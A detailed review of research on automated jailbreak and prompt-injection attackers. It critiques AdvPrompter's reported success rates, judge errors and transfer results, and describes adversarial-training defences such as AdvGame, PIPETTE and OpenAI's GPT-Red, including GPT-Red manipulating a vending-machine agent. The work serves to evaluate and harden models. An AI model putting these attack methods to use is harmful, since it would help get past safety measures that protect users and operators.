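With a single attempt on Vicuna-7B, AdvPrompter succeeded on 33.4% of the test instructions, while one universal AutoDAN suffix succeeded on 63.2%. Allowing ten attempts adds 54 points to AdvPrompter's rate and 22 to AutoDAN's, which puts AdvPrompter ahead.

If every attempt on Vicuna-7B had an independent 33.4% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed 98% of the time. The actual figure is 87.5%, so the prompter's suffixes almost never work on some instructions. On Vicuna-13B the gap is wider, with 89% expected and 67.5% observed.

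The extra attempts also hide overfitting. On Vicuna-7B, AdvPrompter's ASR@10 falls only from 93.3% on training instructions to 87.5% on test instructions, but its ASR@1 falls from 56.7% to 33.4%. The universal AutoDAN suffix succeeds on 53.2% of training instructions and 63.2% of test instructions. With one attempt on this target, the fixed string therefore generalised better than the prompter, although Paulus and colleagues present adaptation to unseen instructions as an advantage of a prompter.

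Even the test figures probably overstate how well the prompter works. Chu and colleagues point out that AdvBench is repetitive, with 24 requests about bombs alone. Unless researchers sort the requests by topic before splitting them, the test set will contain near-copies of training instructions.

Some of the benefit of repeated attempts doesn't come from training. When Paulus and colleagues used Llama-2-7B as the prompter without fine-tuning it, its success rate against Vicuna-7B also rose steadily with the number of attempts, because varied continuations sometimes get a request answered by chance. The trained prompter's rate levelled off at around ten attempts. Its success also depended on the sampling temperature, because a low temperature gave nearly the same suffix every time and a high one produced text unlike anything the prompter had learned.

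ASR@10 is still a reasonable measure for an attacker who needs only one useful answer and can recognize it. It is less suitable when the target's operator watches for repeated suspicious requests, because the prompter reduces computing time but not the number of queries.

### When training pays for itself

A prompter is worth training, on time alone, once it has written enough suffixes to make up for the training run:

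$$N=\frac{T_{\text{train}}}{t_{\text{search}}-t_{\text{prompter}}}$$

Training a prompter against a 7-billion-parameter target took 16 hours and 12 minutes. The trained prompter then took about 1.7 seconds per prompt, compared with 20.6 minutes for GCG and 22.9 for AutoDAN. If the hardware was equal, training therefore saves time overall after 43 to 48 prompts. Training used two A100 processors. If each search used only one, the break-even point in processor-hours doubles to about 90 prompts.

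The first preprint of *AdvPrompter*, in 2024, advertised prompts about 800 times faster than existing methods and state-of-the-art results on AdvBench. The speed figure leaves out the training run. With training included, the speed-up over AutoDAN for $N$ prompts is

$$S(N)=\frac{1374\,N}{58{,}320+1.7\,N}$$

where the times are in seconds. That gives a factor of 2.3 for 100 prompts, 23 for 1,000 and 182 for 10,000. In the abstract of the version published at the ICML conference in 2025, Paulus and colleagues say only that the prompter works "in seconds", and they call its results "highly competitive". Both descriptions fit the evidence better.

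The comparison also doesn't account for how often the suffixes succeed. On the training instructions for Vicuna-7B, individual GCG succeeded 99.1% of the time with one suffix per instruction, while AdvPrompter reached 56.7% with one attempt and 93.3% with ten. Individual GCG matched or beat ten attempts by the ordinary AdvPrompter on all six targets. The warm-started prompter did better than GCG on Llama 2, reaching 48.4% with ten attempts against 23.7% for one GCG search. Once trained, a prompter generates ten suffixes in about 17 seconds, which is still some 80 times faster than one AutoDAN search.

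Finding one universal suffix took less time than either, at about six hours, or roughly a third of the prompter's training time. The prompter is faster when the attacker wants ten different attempts, because ten universal suffixes would take close to 60 hours.

Because searches have since become faster, a trained prompter must now attack many more questions before it saves time. Chu and colleagues timed attacks on 160 questions. AdvPrompter took 1,324 minutes, including 40 spent writing the prompts, and GCG took 2,162. At those rates, a prompter becomes faster than GCG after about 97 questions. COLD-Attack, a search that adjusts continuous token scores by gradient, took 578 minutes, which raises the break-even point to about 380 questions. These timings are rough because some of the attacks in the comparison are subject to delays from outside services.

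A newer search is both faster and more successful. *NonTextual Target Attack* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) drops the fixed affirmative opening. Its method, NTA, first adjusts the target model's reply until a safety classifier rates it unsafe, then looks for a suffix that produces a similar reply. Against Llama 3 on AdvBench, NTA took 4.8 hours and AdvPrompter took 30.3, including training. If those times cover the 100 requests in the test sample, a prompter would need to handle about 630 requests before its total time matched NTA's. A single red-teaming exercise may not reach that number, but someone generating training data easily could.

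### What counts as a success

The main AdvPrompter results rely on keyword matching, which counts any reply without a refusal phrase as a success. This method can miss successful attacks and can also count harmless replies as successes. Paulus and colleagues describe a reply that was marked as a failure because it opened with an apology, although it then gave the harmful material. In another case, the suffix turned a request for help with mistreating people into a request for help recognising mistreatment. The target model gave harmless advice, which the check counted as a success.

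The second kind of error is more serious because training can reward it. Neither the adversarial loss nor the readability penalty measures whether the suffix changes the instruction's meaning, so a natural-sounding suffix that makes the request harmless scores well on both.

Di and colleagues consider it a major limitation of AdvPrompter that its suffixes can change the meaning of a request. In one example, the added words turn the name of a weapon into the name of a cake, and the target model gives a recipe. In another, the suffix reverses the request, and the reply describes a website that promotes understanding between cultures. Paulus and colleagues describe their suffixes as veiling an instruction "without changing its meaning", which is not always true.

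Scoring errors matter more when each instruction gets several attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 5% of failed attempts and its errors are independent. If every attempt on an instruction fails, the instruction still has a 5% chance of counting as a success with one attempt, and a 40% chance with ten. So a judge that seems accurate on single replies can be quite misleading for ASR@10.

Paulus and colleagues rescored some of their results with StrongREJECT, which uses GPT-4 to compare the reply with the original instruction. Each pair of results is again for ten attempts and then for one.

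| Target model | Method | Keyword matching | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | AdvPrompter | 87.5 / 33.4 | 72.8 / 22.7 |
| Vicuna-7B | Universal AutoDAN | 84.9 / 63.2 | 71.7 / 51.7 |
| Vicuna-7B | Universal GCG | 82.7 / 36.7 | 69.0 / 46.0 |
| Mistral-7B | AdvPrompter | 96.1 / 54.3 | 85.5 / 35.1 |
| Mistral-7B | Universal AutoDAN | 86.5 / 51.9 | 71.3 / 23.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Universal GCG | 99.0 / 46.2 | 89.3 / 41.4 |

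They conclude that scores fall by 10% to 15% and that the order of the methods stays the same. The order holds with ten attempts, but with one attempt on Mistral, AdvPrompter falls from first place to second and GCG rises from last to first. AdvPrompter's single-attempt score also drops by about a third on both targets, which fits the complaint about harmless rewrites. Oddly, GCG's single-attempt score on Vicuna rises from 36.7 to 46.0 under the supposedly stricter judge.

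The two columns measure slightly different things. StrongREJECT scores each reply from 0 to 1, and a harmful answer told as a story or a joke gets about 0.5. For ten attempts, Paulus and colleagues take the highest score. The 72.8 for Vicuna-7B is therefore an average of highest scores, so the share of instructions that received a fully harmful answer could be well below 72.8%.

Keyword matching overstates harm by an amount that depends on the attack. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) followed GCG runs from start to finish. The search steadily reduced refusals, but among the replies that were not refusals, the highly harmful share hardly changed on all but one target model. For GCG, then, keyword scores overstate harm by a fairly constant factor on most targets. But if a prompter can learn to change the subject, that factor may grow during training.

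### A control without training

Di and colleagues also ran a simple control, using ProAdvPrompter's hand-written template with no trained suffix. By keyword matching, the template alone succeeded 100% of the time against Vicuna-7B, 99% against Vicuna-13B and 100% against Mistral. AdvPrompter's best rates without a warm start were 87.5%, 67.5% and 96.1%. (Their chart shows 98.1% for AdvPrompter on Mistral, which is the original paper's figure for Falcon.)

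The template's score may also include false positives, but if one fixed text defeats a model almost every time, a 90% success rate for AdvPrompter against that model is weak evidence that training a prompter was necessary. Llama 2 and Llama 3 are more informative targets because the template alone almost never defeats them.

Di and colleagues trained AdvPrompter against Llama 3 themselves and measured attack success rates of 47.1% with ten attempts (ASR@10) and 12.5% with one. With a warm start, the rates were 42.3% and 12.5%. The warm start had raised ASR@10 sixfold on Llama 2 but didn't help here, which suggests that its benefit depends on the target, or that a single training run is weak evidence about it.

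### What perplexity filters catch

The claim about AdvPrompter that has held up best is that its suffixes are readable. Their average perplexity ranged from 7 to 87 across the six targets, compared with about 90,000 to 114,000 for universal GCG. The suffixes were least natural against Llama 2, the hardest target, where perplexity was 87, or 159 with the more successful warm-started prompter.

These perplexity figures are biased because Paulus and colleagues measured them with Llama-2-7B, the same model they used to initialize the prompter and to compute the readability penalty during training. A defender using another model might find the suffixes less natural.

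In an outside test, though, Huang and colleagues found that AdvPrompter's suffixes still often worked on Llama 3 behind each of three defences. They measured success with a classifier trained to recognise harmful replies. A perplexity filter cut GCG's success rate from 24% to 5% but left AdvPrompter's unchanged at 58%. AdvPrompter's rate fell to 48% under SmoothLLM, which makes small random changes to copies of the prompt and combines the replies, and to 40% when another model paraphrased the prompt first. Passing the perplexity filter is no longer unusual, however, as it also didn't lower the success rates of COLD-Attack, NTA and three other attacks in the same test.

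How well a perplexity filter catches partly natural suffixes depends on how much text it checks at once. An attacker can dilute the strange text by repeating the plain request, which lowers the average perplexity of the whole prompt. Di and colleagues found that this repetition did not get AmpleGCG's gibberish past a filter that checks short stretches separately. Such a filter lowered ProAdvPrompter's success rate, measured by keyword matching, from 100% to 96% when it checked 20 tokens at a time and to 59% when it checked ten.

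### Transfer to models outside the training

Paulus and colleagues trained AdvPrompter against Vicuna-13B and tried its suffixes for 104 validation instructions on other models, including the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4. They report that AdvPrompter did better than universal GCG and AutoDAN suffixes on every target except Llama 2, which resisted all the methods. On the two OpenAI models, one attempt with AdvPrompter beat the baselines.

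This is the strongest result in favour of adapting the suffix to the instruction, since a universal string found on one model cannot adjust. But the comparison uses keyword matching, and its baselines include no hand-written template. It also provides little evidence about newer models.

Huang and colleagues tested transfer to three larger models with one query per request, and measured success with two classifiers, one from the attack tool GPTFuzzer and one from HarmBench. AdvPrompter's success rates under the two classifiers were 7% and 7% on DeepSeek-R1, 7% and 6% on Grok-3, and 15% and 0% on Llama-3-70B. The gap on Llama-3-70B, for the same attack, shows how uncertain such small rates are. NTA's suffixes transferred better, with rates between 20% and 35%. Without a success rate for the same requests sent without a suffix, it is hard to tell how much of a 7% rate comes from the suffix.

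### Asking plainly

Chu and colleagues did include that control in their comparison. They wrote and collected 160 questions, ten for each of 16 kinds of content that providers forbid, and sent them to each model with and without an attack. GPT-4 judged the replies by three criteria, including whether the reply gave the information the attacker wanted. Its labels matched those of human annotators on about 95% of 640 sampled replies.

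| Target model | No attack | AdvPrompter | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| ChatGLM3 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Llama 2 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.57 |

On average, adding AdvPrompter's suffix to a question made a useful answer less likely than asking the question alone. On Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, the suffix cut the rate of useful answers by more than half. Many of the questions concern topics that models discuss freely despite their providers' policies, such as political campaigning, so a bad suffix could lower the rate a lot. A suffix that turns the request into a different one would have this effect, although Chu and colleagues did not test that explanation.

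The result is a poor estimate of what the original prompter can do, because the study used an early checkpoint of TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters instead of 7 billion. The researchers suggest both its size and the unfamiliar questions as reasons for the poor performance. The result is still a fair warning about how easily a prompter fails outside its training conditions. The best attack in the study was the random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues, which starts from a hand-written template and averaged 0.85.

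### HarmBench and newer targets

AdvBench is an old and narrow test, and Paulus and colleagues added HarmBench for the ICML version of their paper. In the abstract, they describe their results on both sets as highly competitive but give no figures. Other researchers have also reported results on HarmBench. In Basani and Zhang's comparison, AdvPrompter did about as well on it as GASP. Huang and colleagues tested five targets, including Qwen3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Each of their results is a pair of percentages, the first from the GPTFuzzer classifier and the second from the HarmBench classifier.

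| Target model | AdvPrompter on AdvBench | AdvPrompter on HarmBench | NTA on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 47 / 58 | 37 / 69 | 90 / 95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40 / 41 | 28 / 46 | 90 / 86 |
| Mistral-7B | 63 / 69 | 43 / 61 | 91 / 91 |
| Vicuna-7B | 57 / 50 | 33 / 55 | 91 / 91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 52 / 59 | 42 / 59 | 92 / 90 |

AdvPrompter's rank among the seven older attacks in the comparison depends on the classifier. Its HarmBench average is 58% by the HarmBench classifier, the highest of the seven, but 37% by the GPTFuzzer classifier, the fifth highest. NTA, Huang and colleagues' own method, averages about 91% by both. NTA uses GPTFuzzer to guide its search, but its score is nearly the same by the HarmBench classifier, which the search doesn't use.

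General-purpose models used as judges disagree just as much. For AdvPrompter on Llama 3, GPT-4o counted 56% of attacks as successful, Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted 52%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro counted 45%. That spread is moderate, but other attacks' scores also changed with the judge, so AdvPrompter ranked second of the eight attacks with Claude and sixth with GPT-4o. ECLIPSE, another attack, scored 71% with GPT-4o and 13% with Claude.

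### The same attack in three papers

Vicuna-7B appears in three of these studies, so we can compare its results to see how much they depend on who measured them. The GCG column gives results for a separate search on each request.

| Study | Judge | AdvPrompter | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulus and colleagues | Refusal phrases | 33% with one attempt, 88% with ten | 99% |
| Chu and colleagues | GPT-4 | 58% | 87% |
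| Huang and colleagues, default settings | GPTFuzzer / HarmBench classifiers | 55% / 59% | 28% / 21% |

GCG's success rate ranges from 21% to 99% across studies, likely in part because the studies used different requests. In Chu and colleagues' test, the plain questions alone succeeded half the time. GCG's stopping rule is another likely cause. In the default settings that Huang and colleagues used, the search ends at the first reply without a refusal phrase, even if a stricter judge would reject that reply. A longer search might have found a better suffix. The same algorithm can therefore score nearly perfectly by keyword matching and poorly by a classifier.

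Faulty code also makes reported success rates less reliable. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for this kind of research, corrects errors in how existing tools filter tokens, apply chat templates and generate replies in batches. The corrections alone raised attack success rates by up to 28%. An error that large exceeds most gaps between methods in the original AdvPrompter table, and it would usually make a baseline look worse than it is.

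More recent trained attackers have closed part of the gap with search, at least by one measure. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains an attacker together with a defending model. The attacker writes each prompt in one pass, without search, and can write up to 500 tokens. Its success on HarmBench was comparable to that of GCG, and to that of PAIR and TAP, in which an attacker model keeps revising its prompt in response to the target's replies. This result again depends on having ten attempts per request.

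The targets in all these tests are old or small by the standards of late 2026. The most capable ones, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3, appear only in the transfer test, where AdvPrompter succeeded about 7% of the time. No comparison includes a suffix prompter trained against a current frontier model. The attackers that were tested on newer commercial models were trained with reinforcement learning, and most of their results concern prompt injection, so they don't show how well suffix prompters would work on current models.

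## Can a trained prompter make the target model safer?

When a developer fine-tunes the target model on a prompter's attacks paired with refusals, the prompter's weights stay fixed and the target's change.

### Fine-tuning on generated suffixes

Paulus and colleagues tried this on Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. For each model, they used the best prompter trained against it to generate 2,000 adversarial prompts, and set a refusal as the correct reply to each. They then fine-tuned the model on this data with low-rank updates, in a single pass. The table gives attack success rates on validation instructions, with six attempts and with one, and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

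| Target model | ASR@6 / ASR@1 before | ASR@6 / ASR@1 after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 81.8 / 43.3 | 3.8 / 0.9 | 47.1 | 46.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 93.3 / 58.7 | 1.9 / 0.0 | 59.4 | 59.1 |

These tests used the same prompter that wrote the training data, so the models had only learned to refuse its style of suffix. A real attacker would adapt, so Paulus and colleagues trained the prompter further against the hardened models. After this training, it was about a third as effective as it had been against the original models.

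For Vicuna, a third of the original single-attempt rate is about 14%. If six attempts were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed at that rate is about 60%, compared with the 3.8% in the table. Real attempts are not independent, so 60% is too high, but the hardened model is much less safe against a prompter that keeps learning than the table suggests.

The experiment also does not show whether the hardened models refuse harmless requests, because it reports only attack success, adversarial loss and MMLU. All 2,000 generated examples train the model to refuse, and a model that refused everything would have a perfect safety score. MMLU would not necessarily reveal the problem, because evaluators often score it by comparing the probabilities of the answer letters, and a model can give the correct letter the highest probability even if it refuses most requests in conversation.

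The scoring also favours the defence, because the fine-tuning taught the models to produce the refusal phrases that keyword matching detects. The training may still leave the weakness Qi and colleagues described, since it teaches the model to refuse from the first word but not to stop once it has started to comply.

### Two models with opposed goals

The natural next step is to repeat the process, retraining the prompter against each hardened model and hardening the model again. Paulus and colleagues left this to future work. It looks like the alternation inside AdvPrompterTrain, but there the search step and the fitting step both serve the attacker's objective. Here the two models want opposite things. If $S(\theta,\phi)$ is the success rate of a prompter with weights $\theta$ against a target with weights $\phi$, the developer is trying to solve

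$$\min_{\phi}\ \max_{\theta}\ S(\theta,\phi)$$

The solution is the target model that does best against the prompter most dangerous to it. Fine-tuning against a fixed prompter lowers $S$ for only one value of $\theta$. The maximum over prompters is at least as high as the value for any single prompter, so a test with a fixed attacker can understate the risk but cannot overstate it.

Repeated rounds of training can also cycle without making the target safer. Suppose there are two tricks, and the target can guard against only one at a time. Each trick works 10% of the time when the target is guarding against it and 90% otherwise. The prompter uses the first trick until the target learns to resist it, and success falls to 10%. The prompter then switches to the second trick, and success returns to 90% until the target learns to resist that one and forgets the first. Every round ends with a success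 rate of 10%, which looks reassuring, but the other trick would still work 90% of the time. The target would do better to choose at random which trick to guard against, which would limit any prompter to an average success rate of 50%.

A real model can often learn to resist both tricks, so cycling is not inevitable. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* argues that its version of the game has a single equilibrium, a pair of models where neither can do better by changing alone. The best reply to a prompt does not depend on how often the attacker sends it, so an ideal defender has one best policy, and the attacker has one best response to that policy. But the argument assumes that the ideal defender can choose each reply separately and is given the request that the prompt came from. A real defender receives only the prompt and uses the same weights for every reply, so learning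 to resist one attack can make it more vulnerable to another.

### AdvGame

In 2025, Anselm Paulus, the first author of *AdvPrompter*, followed it with AdvGame, the method in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*. Its attacker rewrites whole requests, both harmful and harmless, instead of adding suffixes. A judge model rejects any rewrite that changes a request's meaning, as AdvPrompter's suffixes sometimes did.

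The defender's goal is to answer harmless requests and deflect harmful ones by offering safe, related information. The attacker's goal is to get harmful requests answered and harmless ones deflected, so a defender that refuses everything would lose on all the harmless requests.

Swapping the two goals forces the attacker to disguise one kind of request as the other. A simpler design would give the attacker the exact negative of the defender's reward, but the attacker could then win by making the defender write gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good deflection.

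For each request, the attacker writes two prompts, and the defender answers each one twice. The judge picks the better answer to each prompt, then compares the two prompts by those better answers, so an attack has to work even when the defender does relatively well. Both models learn from these comparisons by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

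Here $y^+$ is the preferred text, $y^-$ the rejected one, $\pi$ the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the same model before training, and $\sigma$ the logistic function. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from rejected to preferred text, and the constant $\beta$, set to 0.1, limits how far the model moves from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The judge compares finished texts, so no gradient has to pass through the sampling.

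The next table shows results for AdvGame and for the method in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, both with Qwen2.5-7B as the defender. The middle columns give attack success on four sets of prompts written in advance. DAN is a collection of jailbreaks that people shared online. The last column gives the share of requests that the model answered from a set of harmless requests designed to resemble harmful ones.

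| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, as tested for AdvGame | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 | 38.6 | 100.0 |
| AdvGame, fixed attacker | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 | not reported | not reported |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 1.2 | 94.4 |
| Untrained, as tested in *Learning to Attack and Defend* | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 23.7 | 99.2 |
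| *Learning to Attack and Defend*, 7B attacker | 8.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 2.0 | 95.6 |
| *Learning to Attack and Defend*, 14B attacker | 4.7 | 21.2 | 24.0 | 1.7 | 88.8 |

AdvGame also reduced the success of attacks that searched for new prompts against the hardened model. TAP's success rate fell from 48.8% to 10.0%, and PAIR's from 45.0% to 7.2%. GCG still succeeded 25.3% of the time, down from 61.6%. The training covers only readable attacks and leaves gibberish to perplexity filters. AdvGame's own attacker succeeded 11.3% of the time, but it had been trained alongside the defender. Unlike AdvPrompter's attacker, none of the attackers in this comparison had been trained further against the finished defender.

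Training the attacker to attack, rather than only to write in the required format, roughly halved the attack success rate on WildJailbreak but made little difference on HarmBench. Two other choices mattered more. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 30.8% when the judge scored replies one at a time instead of comparing them. It rose to 49.5% when the two models generated text with their latest weights instead of a running average of recent ones. The averaging seems to make training steadier by keeping each model from changing too much in response to the other's latest update.

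The defence worked less well on Llama-3.1-8B. Attack success on DAN fell only from 49.3% to 42.0%, and the share of harmless lookalike requests that the model answered dropped from 98.8% to 69.9%. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* describes the loss of compliance as slight, which is fair for Qwen but not for this result. On XSTest, another set of harmless requests, the Llama model's compliance rose from 84.4% to 88.0%, so a single test of over-refusal can be misleading.

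### Giving the attacker a head start

*Learning to Attack and Defend* trains both models with GRPO, even though GRPO was unstable in the AdvGame experiments. It updates one model for ten steps while the other stays fixed, then switches. The defender trains on a mix of harmful and harmless requests, and it earns a separate reward for answering the harmless ones helpfully.

The attacker first trains alone. If both models start from scratch, the defender soon blocks nearly every attack, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. The results are then too uniform for GRPO to learn much from. Average attack success on WildJailbreak was 21.8% with the head start and 32.1% without it. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because each version was run only three times and results without the head start varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16.9 points.

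A larger attacker produced a more robust defender, as the table shows, but that defender also answered fewer harmless requests, so some of its extra safety may come from refusing more often. Both defenders remained vulnerable to DAN prompts. *Learning to Attack and Defend* suggests that this may be because the attacker used a narrow range of tricks, so the defenders had not trained against anything like those prompts.

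The two methods are hard to rank because their tests gave even the untrained model different scores. For example, *Learning to Attack and Defend* reports that its defender answered 95.6% of XSTest's harmless requests, compared with 81.2% for AdvGame's. But the untrained model answered 95.6% in the first test and 82.4% in the second, so neither method changed the result much.

### More successful attacks, less useful training data

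*PIPETTE* tests whether developers should choose the attacker with the highest success rate to generate training data against prompt injection. It ran RL-Hammer and PISmith on 560 agent tasks, collected every injection that worked, and trained the agent to resist them. It then tested the agent on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three attacks that were not used in training.

The table shows the highest success rate that any of the three attacks reached after the agent was trained, either by imitating correct behaviour or by reinforcement learning (RL). Utility is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when not under attack. Before training, utility was 61.9% for Qwen3-4B and 40.2% for Llama-3.1-8B.

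| Agent | Source of attacks | Training tasks attacked successfully | Worst attack after RL | Worst attack after imitation | Utility after RL | Utility after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 33.4% | 27.5% | 15.0% | 54.6% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 68.8% | 47.5% | 12.5% | 60.8% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | PIPETTE | 70.5% | 20.0% | 2.5% | 59.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RL-Hammer | 25.2% | 25.0% | 15.0% | 29.9% | 15.5% |
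| Llama-3.1-8B | PISmith | 27.3% | 27.5% | 20.0% | 25.8% | 16.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 41.1% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 35.1% | 29.9% |

On Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on twice as many training tasks as RL-Hammer. After reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks, the worst new attack succeeded against the agent on 19 of the 40 tasks, compared with 11 after training on RL-Hammer's. The other three comparisons differ by only one or two tasks. They don't show that PISmith's data is worse, but they give no sign that its extra successes helped.

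Training on data from PIPETTE's own attacker, which earns extra reward for new strategies, produced the most robust agent in all four settings. That attacker also collected the most injections, so variety may not fully explain the result.

Imitation gave lower attack success than reinforcement learning in every case, but it usually left the model worse at ordinary tasks. On Llama, training on RL-Hammer's attacks cut utility from 40.2% to 15.5%. A chatbot can safely refuse a harmful request, but an agent under attack should still finish its user's legitimate task. If it learns to stop whenever it reads something suspicious, it becomes useless for much of its work.

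PIPETTE reduces this cost by rewarding individual tokens. During training, the developer knows exactly which text is the injection. For each token $y_j$ that the agent writes, the method compares its probability under two added notes, one telling the agent to ignore the injection ($z^+$) and one telling it to obey ($z^-$):

$$r_j=\log\frac{\pi(y_j\mid H,z^+,y_{<j})}{\pi(y_j\mid H,z^-,y_{<j})}$$

$H$ is everything the agent has read and done so far. A token with a probability of 0.6 under the first note and 0.2 under the second scores about 1.1. The agent therefore gets feedback when it starts to follow the injection, instead of a single judgment of a long series of actions. It also learns to reason about whether tool output contains instructions and whether its next action serves the user's task. With these changes, utility ended slightly above the untrained level on both models, at 64.9%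 and 41.2%.

The full method also did well against searches that could make about 250 attempts per task. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a genetic search succeeded on 92.5% of tasks before training and 10.0% after it. On Qwen3.6-27B, the rate fell from 70.0% to 5.0%, or two tasks out of 40. The model writing the attacks had only 4 billion parameters, so a stronger one might do better.

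*PIPETTE* makes a single pass, so it does not train a new attacker against the hardened agent. It suggests that a second round might produce too few successes for the attacker to learn from. A sequence of easier targets, as in *Climbing the Hill*, might avoid this problem.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI has applied the same idea on a far larger scale, training an attacker called GPT-Red with about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent GPT-5 models. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) call this the largest safety training run ever documented. GPT-Red was trained mainly on prompt injection and less on jailbreaks.

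OpenAI calls the method self-play, although the attacker and defenders are separate models. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The system picks a task, a defender and a goal for the attacker, such as making an agent leak simulated private data.
2. The attacker drafts text for one place that an outsider could plausibly control, such as an email or a web page.
3. It tests drafts on the defender and revises them. It sometimes sees everything the defender did, often with token probabilities.
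4. Automatic checks give zero reward to attacks that break the rules.
5. The final attack goes into the task, and the defender continues from there. The attacker earns a reward if it reaches its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task.

In early runs with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore used many defenders with different strengths, so that no single approach would beat them all. In a test with nine fixed defenders, attacks found against one did not always work on the others, which suggests the attacker had adapted to each.

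OpenAI also looked for signs of forgetting by pairing saved versions of the attacker with saved versions of the defender from a smaller run. Later attackers did better against nearly every version of the defender. If the two models had been cycling through the same strategies, later attackers would have lost some of their ability to beat earlier defenders. OpenAI's most direct evidence that training the attacker helps the defence comes from related experiments. Defenders trained against a learning attacker became more robust on held-out tests than those trained against fixed attackers, even fixed attackers that could revise their drafts.

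GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and trained against OpenAI's models up to and including GPT-5.5. To compare it with people, Wallace and colleagues used scenarios from a prompt-injection competition held in late 2025. They removed each human-written attack, had a model write a new one, and tried it on GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human attackers when it wrote a single attack and did better when it could test drafts first. GPT-Red succeeded most often, well ahead of the human attackers. The comparison only tested how well the models wrote attacks for scenarios that others had designed, and Wallace and colleagues note that people might find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

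Two other tests used systems outside GPT-Red's training. In the first, which had ten data-theft scenarios against a coding agent, GPT-Red did about as well as GPT-5.5 on the easy scenarios, but kept finding attacks on the harder ones, where GPT-5.5 stalled. The second target was an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

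### What GPT-Red did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI then included GPT-Red's attacks in GPT-5.6's training. Wallace and colleagues trained on the weaker half of a collection of attacks and tested on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each area of use, and all of agentic coding, for testing. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best case.

Other results were stronger. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 directly in the competition scenarios and could test drafts, it succeeded less than 4% of the time. GPT-5.6 also resisted every human-written attack from the competition, after one grading error was corrected. It resisted 95.9% of attacks of one difficult type, which imitates the model's own reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI also reports one-sixth as many failures on its hardest test of direct prompt injection, where the attack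 comes in the user's own message. According to The Hacker News (2026), that comparison is with GPT-5.5, released four months earlier.

These comparisons do not isolate GPT-Red's contribution. GPT-5.6 differs from earlier models in many ways, and OpenAI had used weaker versions of the attacker in training since GPT-5.2. A clean test would compare two versions of GPT-5.6 that differ only in whether GPT-Red's attacks were used in training.

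The test against GPT-5.6 also used an attacker with fixed weights. GPT-Red could revise its drafts, but it had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. Further training made AdvPrompter much more effective against its hardened targets, so the 4% figure may not hold for an attacker trained against GPT-5.6.

Outside evidence is consistent with this, at least for the less robust versions of the model. In *Climbing the Hill*, attackers trained against GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra often succeeded against them, although on a different benchmark from OpenAI's.

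Outsiders can attack GPT-5.6 through its public interface, but they can't repeat most of OpenAI's tests. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) describes GPT-Red as an internal system. Many of the training tasks and held-out datasets are also internal, and five of the six direct-injection benchmarks consist of attacks that GPT-Red wrote. Wallace and colleagues describe the computation only by comparison with other OpenAI runs. They say they measured over-refusal but give no figures for it alongside the robustness results, so readers can't tell how much usefulness the model lost as it became more robust.

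### Should developers release trained attackers?

One argument for releasing the attacker is that outside groups could check such claims by rerunning the tests, training the attacker further against the hardened model and measuring over-refusal. Developers with smaller budgets could also use it to harden their own models. Few could match the computing power OpenAI uses. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reports using the equivalent of more than 700,000 A100 processor hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, though that passage doesn't mention GPT-Red. AdvPrompter's training run took about 32 A100 hours.

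A trained attacker has a skill that is hard to get just by removing a model's safety training. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, a version of Qwen2.5-14B without safety training got GPT-4.1 to comply with 25.5% of HarmBench requests in a single message. After being trained to attack, the same base model reached 79.5%. With up to five messages, it succeeded on 82% to 93% of requests against three models it had never trained against. Anyone who downloaded such an attacker could use it immediately, including against models whose developers had no chance to prepare.

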